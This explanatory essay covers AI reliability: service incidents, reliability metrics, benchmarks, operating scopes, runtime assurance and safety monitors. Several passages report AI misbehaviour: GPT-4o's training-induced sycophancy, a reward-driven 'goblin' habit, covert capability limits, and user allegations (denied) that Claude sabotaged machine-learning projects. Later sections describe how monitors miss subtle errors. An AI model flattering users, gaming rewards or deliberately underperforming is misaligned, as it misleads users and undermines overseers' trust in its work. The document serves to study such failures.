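| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | System prompt |

The first was a decision Anthropic made to get faster replies, after its tests had shown only slightly worse results. The second was a bug in a feature that should have cleared old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, the feature kept clearing reasoning at every turn after that, so the model continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also made it hard to reproduce.

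The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Weeks of testing showed no harm. Later, the engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop.

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. The programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame, which seems right for these three changes. Many customers were less satisfied. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company had at first implied that users were largely at fault. Some customers suspected that it was short of computing power and rationing it. Anthropic denies deliberately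 degrading its models, but shorter reasoning also uses less computing power, so the first change fits either explanation. Nolan also reports that the head of one security firm claimed his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the system prompt change.

### Working infrastructure, wrong behaviour

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

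OpenAI's account mentions no fault in the chips or serving code. The servers were correctly running weights that training had made sycophantic, so the model would have produced the same flattery on other hardware. The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

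OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem, in an early assessment, to a combination of training changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The usual evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but this was poor evidence because people often like being agreed with. The trial relied on much the same signal as the new reward, so it missed the same problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

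#### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more direct evidence for a training cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Later models put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors even more often.

The engineers first found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. The system prompt, which told the model to be playful, could have caused this, so the engineers looked at the reward used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

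They also tracked the words during training without the Nerdy prompt, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit had spread beyond the setting that rewarded it, probably in part because the model's own answers were reused as training examples. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so its coding product needed an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction hid the habit without removing it from the weights, much as the workaround at Anthropic had hidden the compiler bug.

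### When customers cannot run the tests

A company may also weaken a model's answers deliberately. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed hidden restrictions in June 2026 after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner. It apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model.

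The suspicion returned in November, when users alleged that Claude was deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one developer's comparison between a model Claude had trained for 24,000 steps and one Google's Gemini had trained for 4,000. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that Claude makes mistakes other agents can find.

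The developer's comparison can't show whether Claude performs worse, because the two projects differed in more than the choice of assistant. Repeated trials on identical tasks, graded by people who didn't know which assistant had done the work, could show whether it does, but not why. Customers can keep their own prompts fixed, but only Anthropic can inspect the serving code, swap the weights or check what training rewarded.

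## Measuring how dependably a model behaves

Customers cannot swap a model's weights or read its serving code, but they can measure its behaviour by repeating a task, rewording it and counting the failures. The result depends on what they count, so the same model can look almost perfect by one valid measure and mediocre by another.

### One success or every success

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

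$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

For a task that a model solves 90% of the time, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. With ten attempts, pass@10 is practically 100% and pass^10 is 35%.

Pass@k suits work that is easy to check. A programmer can run tests on four versions of a function and keep one that passes. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work that needs consistency. If an airline's chatbot gives one passenger the wrong fare rule, a correct reply to the next passenger does not help the first.

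Published scores are usually averages over many tasks, so they don't show how the successes are spread across those tasks. These three hypothetical sets of 100 tasks all have an average success rate of 90%.

| Set of tasks | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task solved 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 80 always solved, 20 solved half the time | 90% | 98.75% | 81.25% |
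| 90 always solved, 10 never solved | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A task with a 0% or 100% chance of success keeps that chance over any number of attempts, so pass@k and pass^k differ only because of the tasks in between. An average success rate of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^4 from 65.6% to 90%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) states that pass^k equals the single-attempt rate to the power *k* if runs of a task are independent, and warns that real runs often deviate from this rule. Applying the rule to an average over different tasks adds another error, because it assumes that every task has the same success rate.

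One run per task cannot distinguish the three sets, as a formula from Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, makes clear. Suppose testers draw *M* tasks at random and run each one *N* times. If *ρ* is a task's true success rate and *τ*² is the variance of *ρ* between tasks, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

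In the first set, *τ*² is zero and *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) is 0.09, and in the last set these values are swapped. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 3 percentage points in both sets. With nine runs each, it falls to 1 point in the first set but stays at 3 in the last, where further runs on the same 100 tasks add no information. To learn more about other tasks, testers need to add new ones. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, no number of attempts can correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

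### Sixteen attempts at easy questions

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 prompts that most people find easy. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original "seed" and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, order or layout.

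The family score is the chance that a model gets 16 attempts right, four at each of the four prompts. The researchers estimated it from six runs per prompt. If *c* of the six runs are right, the prompt's pass^4 is the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain no mistake:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each prompt scores 100% for six right answers in six runs, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for fewer. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so one wrong answer in 24 runs cuts it from 100% to 33%.

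| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. The best family score was 92.4%.

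Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the top models solved at least one prompt in nearly every family. This is a lenient test of ability, since one success in 16 attempts at any of the four prompts is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's other scores suggest a different explanation, because its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are within half a point of each other, as in the set of always-solved and never-solved tasks. It seems to fail about 11 of the 544 prompts nearly every time and solve nearly all the others every time, so retrying would seldom help. If its mistakes were spread evenly over all the prompts, it would get all 16 attempts at a prompt right only 70% of the time.

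Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic, with a 31-point gap between pass@4 and pass^4. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

Among the top 12 models, the failures in a family were usually all on one of its four prompts, and different models often failed on the same one. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts produced 11 failures between them. A correct answer to one question is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect that a model will answer a near-copy correctly.

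About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. Longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its family score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

#### How the researchers chose the prompts

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four runs. They applied a similar rule to the variants, using a panel of seven models. They also wanted questions on which a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The test excludes easy questions that the panel always answered correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on easy questions in general is probably much lower than its 2.2% on this test. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished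 collecting prompts, so the researchers did not select prompts against them, although new models may share weaknesses with older ones.

People did less well on the test than its name suggests. The researchers kept a seed only if at least three of four people had solved it without a calculator or other tools. Even on the seeds they kept, people were right 90.8% of the time, and the researchers attributed every miss to human error. They did not test whether a person could get all 16 attempts right. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time.

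The scores also depend on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting them is reasonable for a user who needs an answer, but not for one who cares only about false statements.

### Consistency separate from accuracy

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power expect more from a reliable system than repeated success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics.

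| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Faulty tools, altered data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence indicate whether it succeeded? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining the two |
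| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

An agent has good calibration if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident. It has good discrimination if it is more confident on the tasks it succeeds at than on those it fails.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. The first set had 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. The second had 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench* and left out another 24 in which earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

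For a task that an agent solves a share *p* of the time, outcome consistency is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

Outcome consistency equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The three sets of tasks with 90% average success have outcome consistencies of 0.64, 0.80 and 1.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on the others. Agents usually coped with failing tools, but some were sensitive to how the user worded a request. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved only on the airline tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve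 a task.

The gains look small partly because of how the overall score is calculated. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so those metrics had little room to rise. Accuracy and overall reliability are also on different scales, so a five-point rise in one is not equivalent to a five-point rise in the other. The finding that agents often fail to repeat their own successes doesn't depend on these scoring choices, and seems more important than the size of the gains.

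Newer models have also improved quickly on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the family score rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Accuracy rose in both cases too, so reliability may not need a separate measure.

#### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more capable is not enough to make them reliable. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also consistent, but say that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder ones. They add that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, a company can identify those tasks and give them to staff, whereas staff have to check everything if it fails on different tasks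 each time.

The formula for outcome consistency helps settle how far each side is right. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its average consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)².

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Measuring consistency adds a great deal when a model is 60% accurate, because its consistency could be almost anything. When a model is 99% accurate, its accuracy nearly determines its consistency, so the objection is correct about this metric for tasks the model has almost mastered. But a company that handles 10,000 requests a day at 99% accuracy still has 100 failures a day, and it can't tell from the accuracy figure whether it could have predicted them. High accuracy on one wording of a task also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on another.

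Unpredictable failure matters less when someone reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable if it works unattended. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use.

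### Reliability for a particular user

Two shops using the same parcel-pricing program can have very different failure rates, and so can people using the same language model. Zhao therefore argues that a high benchmark score is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure how often a particular group of users will experience a failure.

One reason is that tests have different purposes. Zhao compares them to driving lessons and driving tests. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner tries to judge how the learner drives in ordinary conditions. Similarly, a tester looking for faults should choose hard and suspicious cases, but one estimating a failure rate needs cases that match ordinary use. *Humanity's First Exam* is closer to a search for faults than to an estimate of a failure rate.

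One test can serve both purposes if the testers know how often each kind of case occurs in use. Suppose a support bot receives 95% routine questions and 5% billing disputes, and the company tests 500 of each. The bot fails on two routine questions and 50 disputes. The raw failure rate is 5.2%, but weighting by actual use gives

$$0.95 \times 0.4\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 0.88\%$$

Nobody can correct the results of *Humanity's First Exam* this way, because there is no record of how often users ask such questions, and the selection discarded the questions that every panel model answered correctly. As Zhao notes, weighting cannot replace observations from cases the testers excluded.

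#### The effect of wording

Two users may want the same thing and ask for it differently. Zhao therefore separates how often users make a request from how they phrase it. Let *P*(*d*) be the share of requests of type *d*, *K*(*x*|*d*) the share of those requests that use wording *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the model fails on that wording. The overall failure probability is

$$\sum_d P(d) \sum_x K(x|d)\, f(x)$$

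Suppose a bot fails on 1% of requests worded "cancel my subscription" and 15% of those worded "end my plan". If 80% of customers use the first wording and 20% the second, the bot fails on 3.8% of cancellation requests. In a group where 60% use the second wording, perhaps because they are translating from another language, it fails on 9.4%. A test that used only the first wording would give 1% for both groups.

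Zhao cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was the largest difference, in a small, old model, and it does not show how often users would encounter the bad formats. Rabanser and colleagues found modest improvements in the latest models they tested, but wording still affected some models much more than others.

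#### The effect of the task mix

The mix of tasks can change both how reliable a model is and which model is the better choice. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a family score of 93.3% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 47.9% on vision tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3% and 62.4%. Weighting these scores for two hypothetical users gives the following results.

| User's tasks | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Claude Fable 5.2 |
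|---|---|---|
| 90% mathematical and symbolic, 10% vision | 88.8% | 81.2% |
| 10% mathematical and symbolic, 90% vision | 52.4% | 64.5% |

The first user should prefer Gemini, and the second should prefer Claude. The published confidence intervals for the two models overlap in both categories, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, if both users relied on an overall ranking, they would choose the same model.

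### A claim about billing disputes

Zhao gives a testable claim for a hypothetical billing-dispute bot that answers questions but cannot change accounts. The company accepts a version of the bot only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of severe failures is below 2.5% per conversation. Severe failures include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that a dispute is resolved.

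The smallest test that could support the claim is one with no severe failures. Using the same reasoning as for the 3/*n* bound, the company needs

$$0.975^n < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.975} = 118.3$$

so it needs 119 independent conversations without a severe failure. One severe failure raises the requirement to 188 conversations, and two raise it to 250.

A company that plans for exactly 119 conversations will often reject a good service. A longer test that allows some failures would be better. With 500 conversations, the company could allow up to six severe failures and still keep the upper bound below 2.5%.

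| True rate of severe failures | Chance of none in 119 | Chance of six or fewer in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 55% | 99% |
| 1% | 30% | 76% |
| 2% | 9% | 13% |

Both tests have at most about a 5% chance of accepting a service whose true rate is 2.5%, but the longer one is much less likely to reject a service that is well within the limit.

The calculation relies on the same assumptions as the 3/*n* bound, including that the oracle is accurate. Customer ratings would be a poor oracle, because a customer who receives a plausible but wrong explanation may leave satisfied. Zhao suggests having experts review a sample of conversations to estimate how often a cheaper automated judge is wrong.

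The company also has to decide when a conversation ends. In Zhao's example, it ends when the bot answers or refers the customer to a person, when the customer leaves, or when the conversation reaches a length limit. The company has to specify how each ending counts. If referrals never count as failures, a bot that refers every dispute to staff will pass easily, so the company would need a second requirement, such as a minimum share of disputes that the bot resolves.

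### Counting factual errors

Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem, because a model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that records abstentions separately. It had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models had no search tools and were told to answer only if they were confident.

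The test company Artificial Analysis, where the researchers work, has since updated the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate" with an unusual denominator:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully right one. Because the rate excludes correct answers, it is very different from the share of the model's answers that are false.

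Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that answers only when it is very sure.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
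|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 30 |
| Wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 9 | 65 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 14% |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 7% |
| Net score | 67 | 25 |

About one in eight of Claude's answers is false, though a reader could easily take "57%" to mean that most are. The two models' definite answers are almost equally trustworthy, although their hallucination rates differ by a factor of eight. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest published rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, at 8%, which shows that a model with little knowledge can score well on this measure.

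The net score is harder to exploit, but under it a wrong answer exactly cancels a right one. That penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in the grading scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a target of 90%, each wrong answer loses nine points, and Claude would score −29 and the cautious model −15. Rescoring old answers like this is a little unfair to Claude, which might have answered fewer questions if it had been told about the heavier penalty. Even so, the score used to choose a model should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do in the intended use.

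The highest net score on this test was 4.8 in November 2025, when a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models. The highest score is now 67. Easier questions don't explain the rise, because the update removed questions that models had already mastered. As with *Humanity's First Exam*, the questions are not a sample of ordinary use, and most products let the model search for facts.

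Repeated checks of products in use can find errors that a fixed set of questions misses. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many of the answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model that keeps giving last year's correct answer is consistent but may now be wrong, so testers also have to keep the answer key up to date.

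## Stating the scope and keeping the system inside it

A model's failure rate depends on who uses it and for what, so a reliability claim has to name both. In 2007 the National Research Council set out a general principle that claims about software's dependability should be explicit, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Some properties also need to be much more dependable than others. In the council's example, a railway might tolerate a wrong "stop" signal once every 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" only once every 100 million hours, because the first delays a train and the second may kill people.

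Writing the scope down is the easier half of the job. Somebody also has to stop the system from working outside it.

### Writing the scope

An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which it should work. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it covers conditions such as weather, place and time of day, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for learned components in aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines an ODD for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The table builds a fuller scope around that ODD. The operating conditions and the definition of failure follow the paper's experiment, and the other rows are illustrative.

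| Part of the scope | Runway detector |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Clear daylight without fog or rain. One runway, fully visible, with distinctive markings. Aircraft 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away and within stated limits for its approach path, roll, pitch and yaw |
| Excluded uses | Night landings; spotting obstacles on the runway |
| Failures covered | No box around the runway, an extra box, or a box that fits badly (its overlap with the true box is under 70% of the area the two cover together) |
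| Version | One set of trained weights, with a named camera and named software |
| Changes that cancel the claim | New weights, camera or software; use at a type of runway missing from the tests |

The exclusion of night landings repeats the daylight condition, but the exclusion of obstacles adds a limit that the operating conditions don't cover. An aircraft can meet every condition while a truck is parked on the runway, and a pilot might assume that software that finds runways would also detect the truck.

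Developers can also check their data against a written scope. Dario and colleagues used a public set of 12,212 synthetic landing images, but only 64% were inside the ODD. They removed the rest before training.

Some conditions are hard to check in use. The images came with the aircraft's position and angle but no record of the weather, so the researchers' automatic check covered only position and angle, and the absence of fog remained an assumption. Assumptions like this can be dangerous, as an accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993 showed. An Airbus's software blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were compressed, on the assumption that the aircraft must otherwise be in the air. The aircraft landed in heavy winds and aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots died. The National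 Research Council reported that the software met its specification flawlessly.

### Changes that cancel the claim

The council treats a modified system as a new system, because a local change can affect parts that nobody touched. The developers then have to re-examine the evidence, although ideally they can reuse most of it.

A claim can also become invalid without any change to the system. Suppose a protection system fails on one demand in 1,000, and its designers expect no more than ten demands a year. It should then fail about once a century. If there turn out to be 200 demands a year, it will fail about once every five years, even though the failure probability per demand was correct. In such a case, the council advises taking the system out of service, or protecting the plant in some other way, until engineers have reworked the argument.

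Learned components have more ways to change. The instruction that lowered Claude Code's scores in April 2026 did not change the model's weights, so a scope that named only the model's version would not have reflected the change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also lists, among the things that could undermine a safety argument, a monitor that becomes out of date as sensors degrade or the surroundings change.

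A condition that cancels a reliability claim is most useful if somebody can tell when it has occurred. For example, the claim might lapse if billing disputes exceed 8% of requests in any week, a threshold that can trigger an alarm. If the condition were only that the mix of requests shifts, people could argue about whether it had been met, because the mix always shifts a little.

### A simple checker around a complex model

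Engineers can sometimes enforce a scope with ordinary software, even around a component that nobody fully understands. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and adds a small program that decides which of them is in charge. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

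1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The deciding program works out where the system could be by the next check if it carried out that command.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the system to safety from there, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

A car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the checks are a tenth of a second apart and the complex controller asks to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. By the next check the car would have covered 2 metres and reached 20.3 metres per second, and would need another 41.2 metres to stop. The deciding program must therefore refuse the command if the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away. At 42 metres, for example, the car can stop in time if it brakes at once, but not if it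 accelerates until the next check.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller chose its command, so that controller can be a neural network with no specification. Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard practice for it. Later work reviewed in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) extended the design to neural controllers and dropped the requirement to verify the simple controller in advance.

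The design depends on having a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback might be to abandon the landing and climb away. The deciding program also needs trustworthy measurements from something other than the learned component, which is a serious obstacle for computer vision. Dario and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for such tasks, so a simple program can't compute the right answer for comparison and can only look for signs that the network's answer may be wrong.

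### How often an unsafe output gets through

If every output passes through a checker, the chance that an unsafe one gets out is

$$P(\text{unsafe output}) = P(\text{model wrong}) \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

If a model is wrong once in 100 outputs and the checker misses one wrong output in ten, one output in 1,000 is both wrong and released. Measuring the two rates separately takes far fewer trials than measuring the combined rate directly, so the formula is attractive to anyone who has to show a very low failure rate.

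*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls the second factor the missed-detection risk and measures it only on outputs that are actually unsafe. A checker's overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because if the model is wrong 1% of the time, a checker that approves everything is 99% accurate but misses every error.

The miss rate also depends on which errors the model makes. In this invented example, a new model makes far fewer obvious errors than the old one but just as many subtle ones.

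| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors (checker misses 1% of them) | 9% of outputs | 1% of outputs |
| Subtle errors (checker misses 90% of them) | 1% of outputs | 1% of outputs |
| All errors | 10% | 2% |
| Errors that get through | 0.99% | 0.91% |
| Miss rate, given an error | 9.9% | 45.5% |

The new model makes a fifth as many errors, but the combined system has hardly improved. Applying the old miss rate to the new model would give a released-error rate of about 0.2% of outputs, less than a quarter of the true figure.

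#### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor, written as ordinary code and using a different sensor, could apply the brakes. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed each trip with the monitor switched on to see whether it would have prevented any crash. These are the results for two versions in heavy vehicle traffic.

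| | Less trained network | More trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later version of the driver crashed 26% less often than the earlier one on its own, but 18% more often with the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well. If the monitor had prevented crashes at the same rates as it did with the earlier version, the later version would have had 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels. The measured average was 0.174.

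This was a very bad driver, and the table shows the most extreme of the four traffic conditions. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can happen, but do not estimate how common it is in real cars. They conclude that engineers need to reassess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network, which removes much of the formula's appeal.

#### Checkers that share the model's blind spots

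A checker is also likely to miss errors if it comes from the same source as the model. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied programs that an AI coding agent had written to play the video game Seaquest. Of the 111 failures that the study calls "blind", the programs' own checks missed 59%, monitors that the same agent wrote later on request missed 30%, and a general monitor missed 3%.

Asking the agent for more thorough monitors did not help. A plain request produced monitors that missed 25% of the 295 failures and raised false alarms in 0.8% of normal games. When the researchers told the agent to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised false alarms in 99.8% of normal games. A low miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

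### Checks that withhold answers

Checkers of this kind can usually only withhold a wrong answer, not correct it, and they withhold some right answers too. Dario and colleagues measured both effects for three simple checks on their runway detector. The first tested whether the aircraft was inside the ODD's limits for position and angle. The second compared the picture's brightness, colour saturation and detail with those of the training images. The third tested for unusual values inside the network. The final column below is calculated from their results, and the other figures are percentages of the 2,212 test images.

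| Checks in use | Wrong outputs withheld | Wrong outputs released | Right outputs withheld | Errors among released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Picture's appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three checks cut the share of images that produced a released error by about half, but they withheld 41% of all outputs to do so. The outputs they released were nearly as likely to be wrong as before. Withholding the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of images, compared with 9.7% for the checks.

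This comparison is a little harsh. A system should refuse images from outside its ODD even when the network happens to be right, so some of the 31% was intended. The checks were also chosen to illustrate a framework, and better ones exist. In a second experiment, the appearance check caught every error with even mild random noise added to the pictures, but only by rejecting practically all of them. Dario and colleagues judge that the checks reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

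InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a similar result for language models. It compared six layers of checking, voting and self-correction, which withheld doubtful records without making the answers more accurate. Replacing generated text with a fixed lookup helped more, where that was possible.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case if the claim is about safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method for building an assurance case for a learned component, and uses a car's stop-sign detector as its worked example.

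| Stage | What the case claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The car is safe if the detector finds any stop sign in its path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres, reports a false one in under 1% of frames, and places signs to within 1.2 metres | Analysis of the car, its brakes and the roads |
| 2. Model requirements | A "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, in all stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to signs, is enough to meet stage 1 | Expert review or simulation |
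| 3. Data | The images suit British roads and cover every workable combination of those conditions | Checks on the images and their labels |
| 4. Training | The developers chose a suitable model and trained it properly | A log of their decisions, and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on images its developers never used | Independent tests, and some proofs of robustness |
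| 6. Deployment | It still meets them in the car | Tests on the car's own computer, and monitoring in use |

The method exposes practical problems. In the example, the training images came from Germany, so somebody had to remove signs that British roads don't have. The stated levels of rain, fog and other conditions give 1,728 combinations, including some that are impossible. The car's computer also needs a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, so the tests have to be run again.

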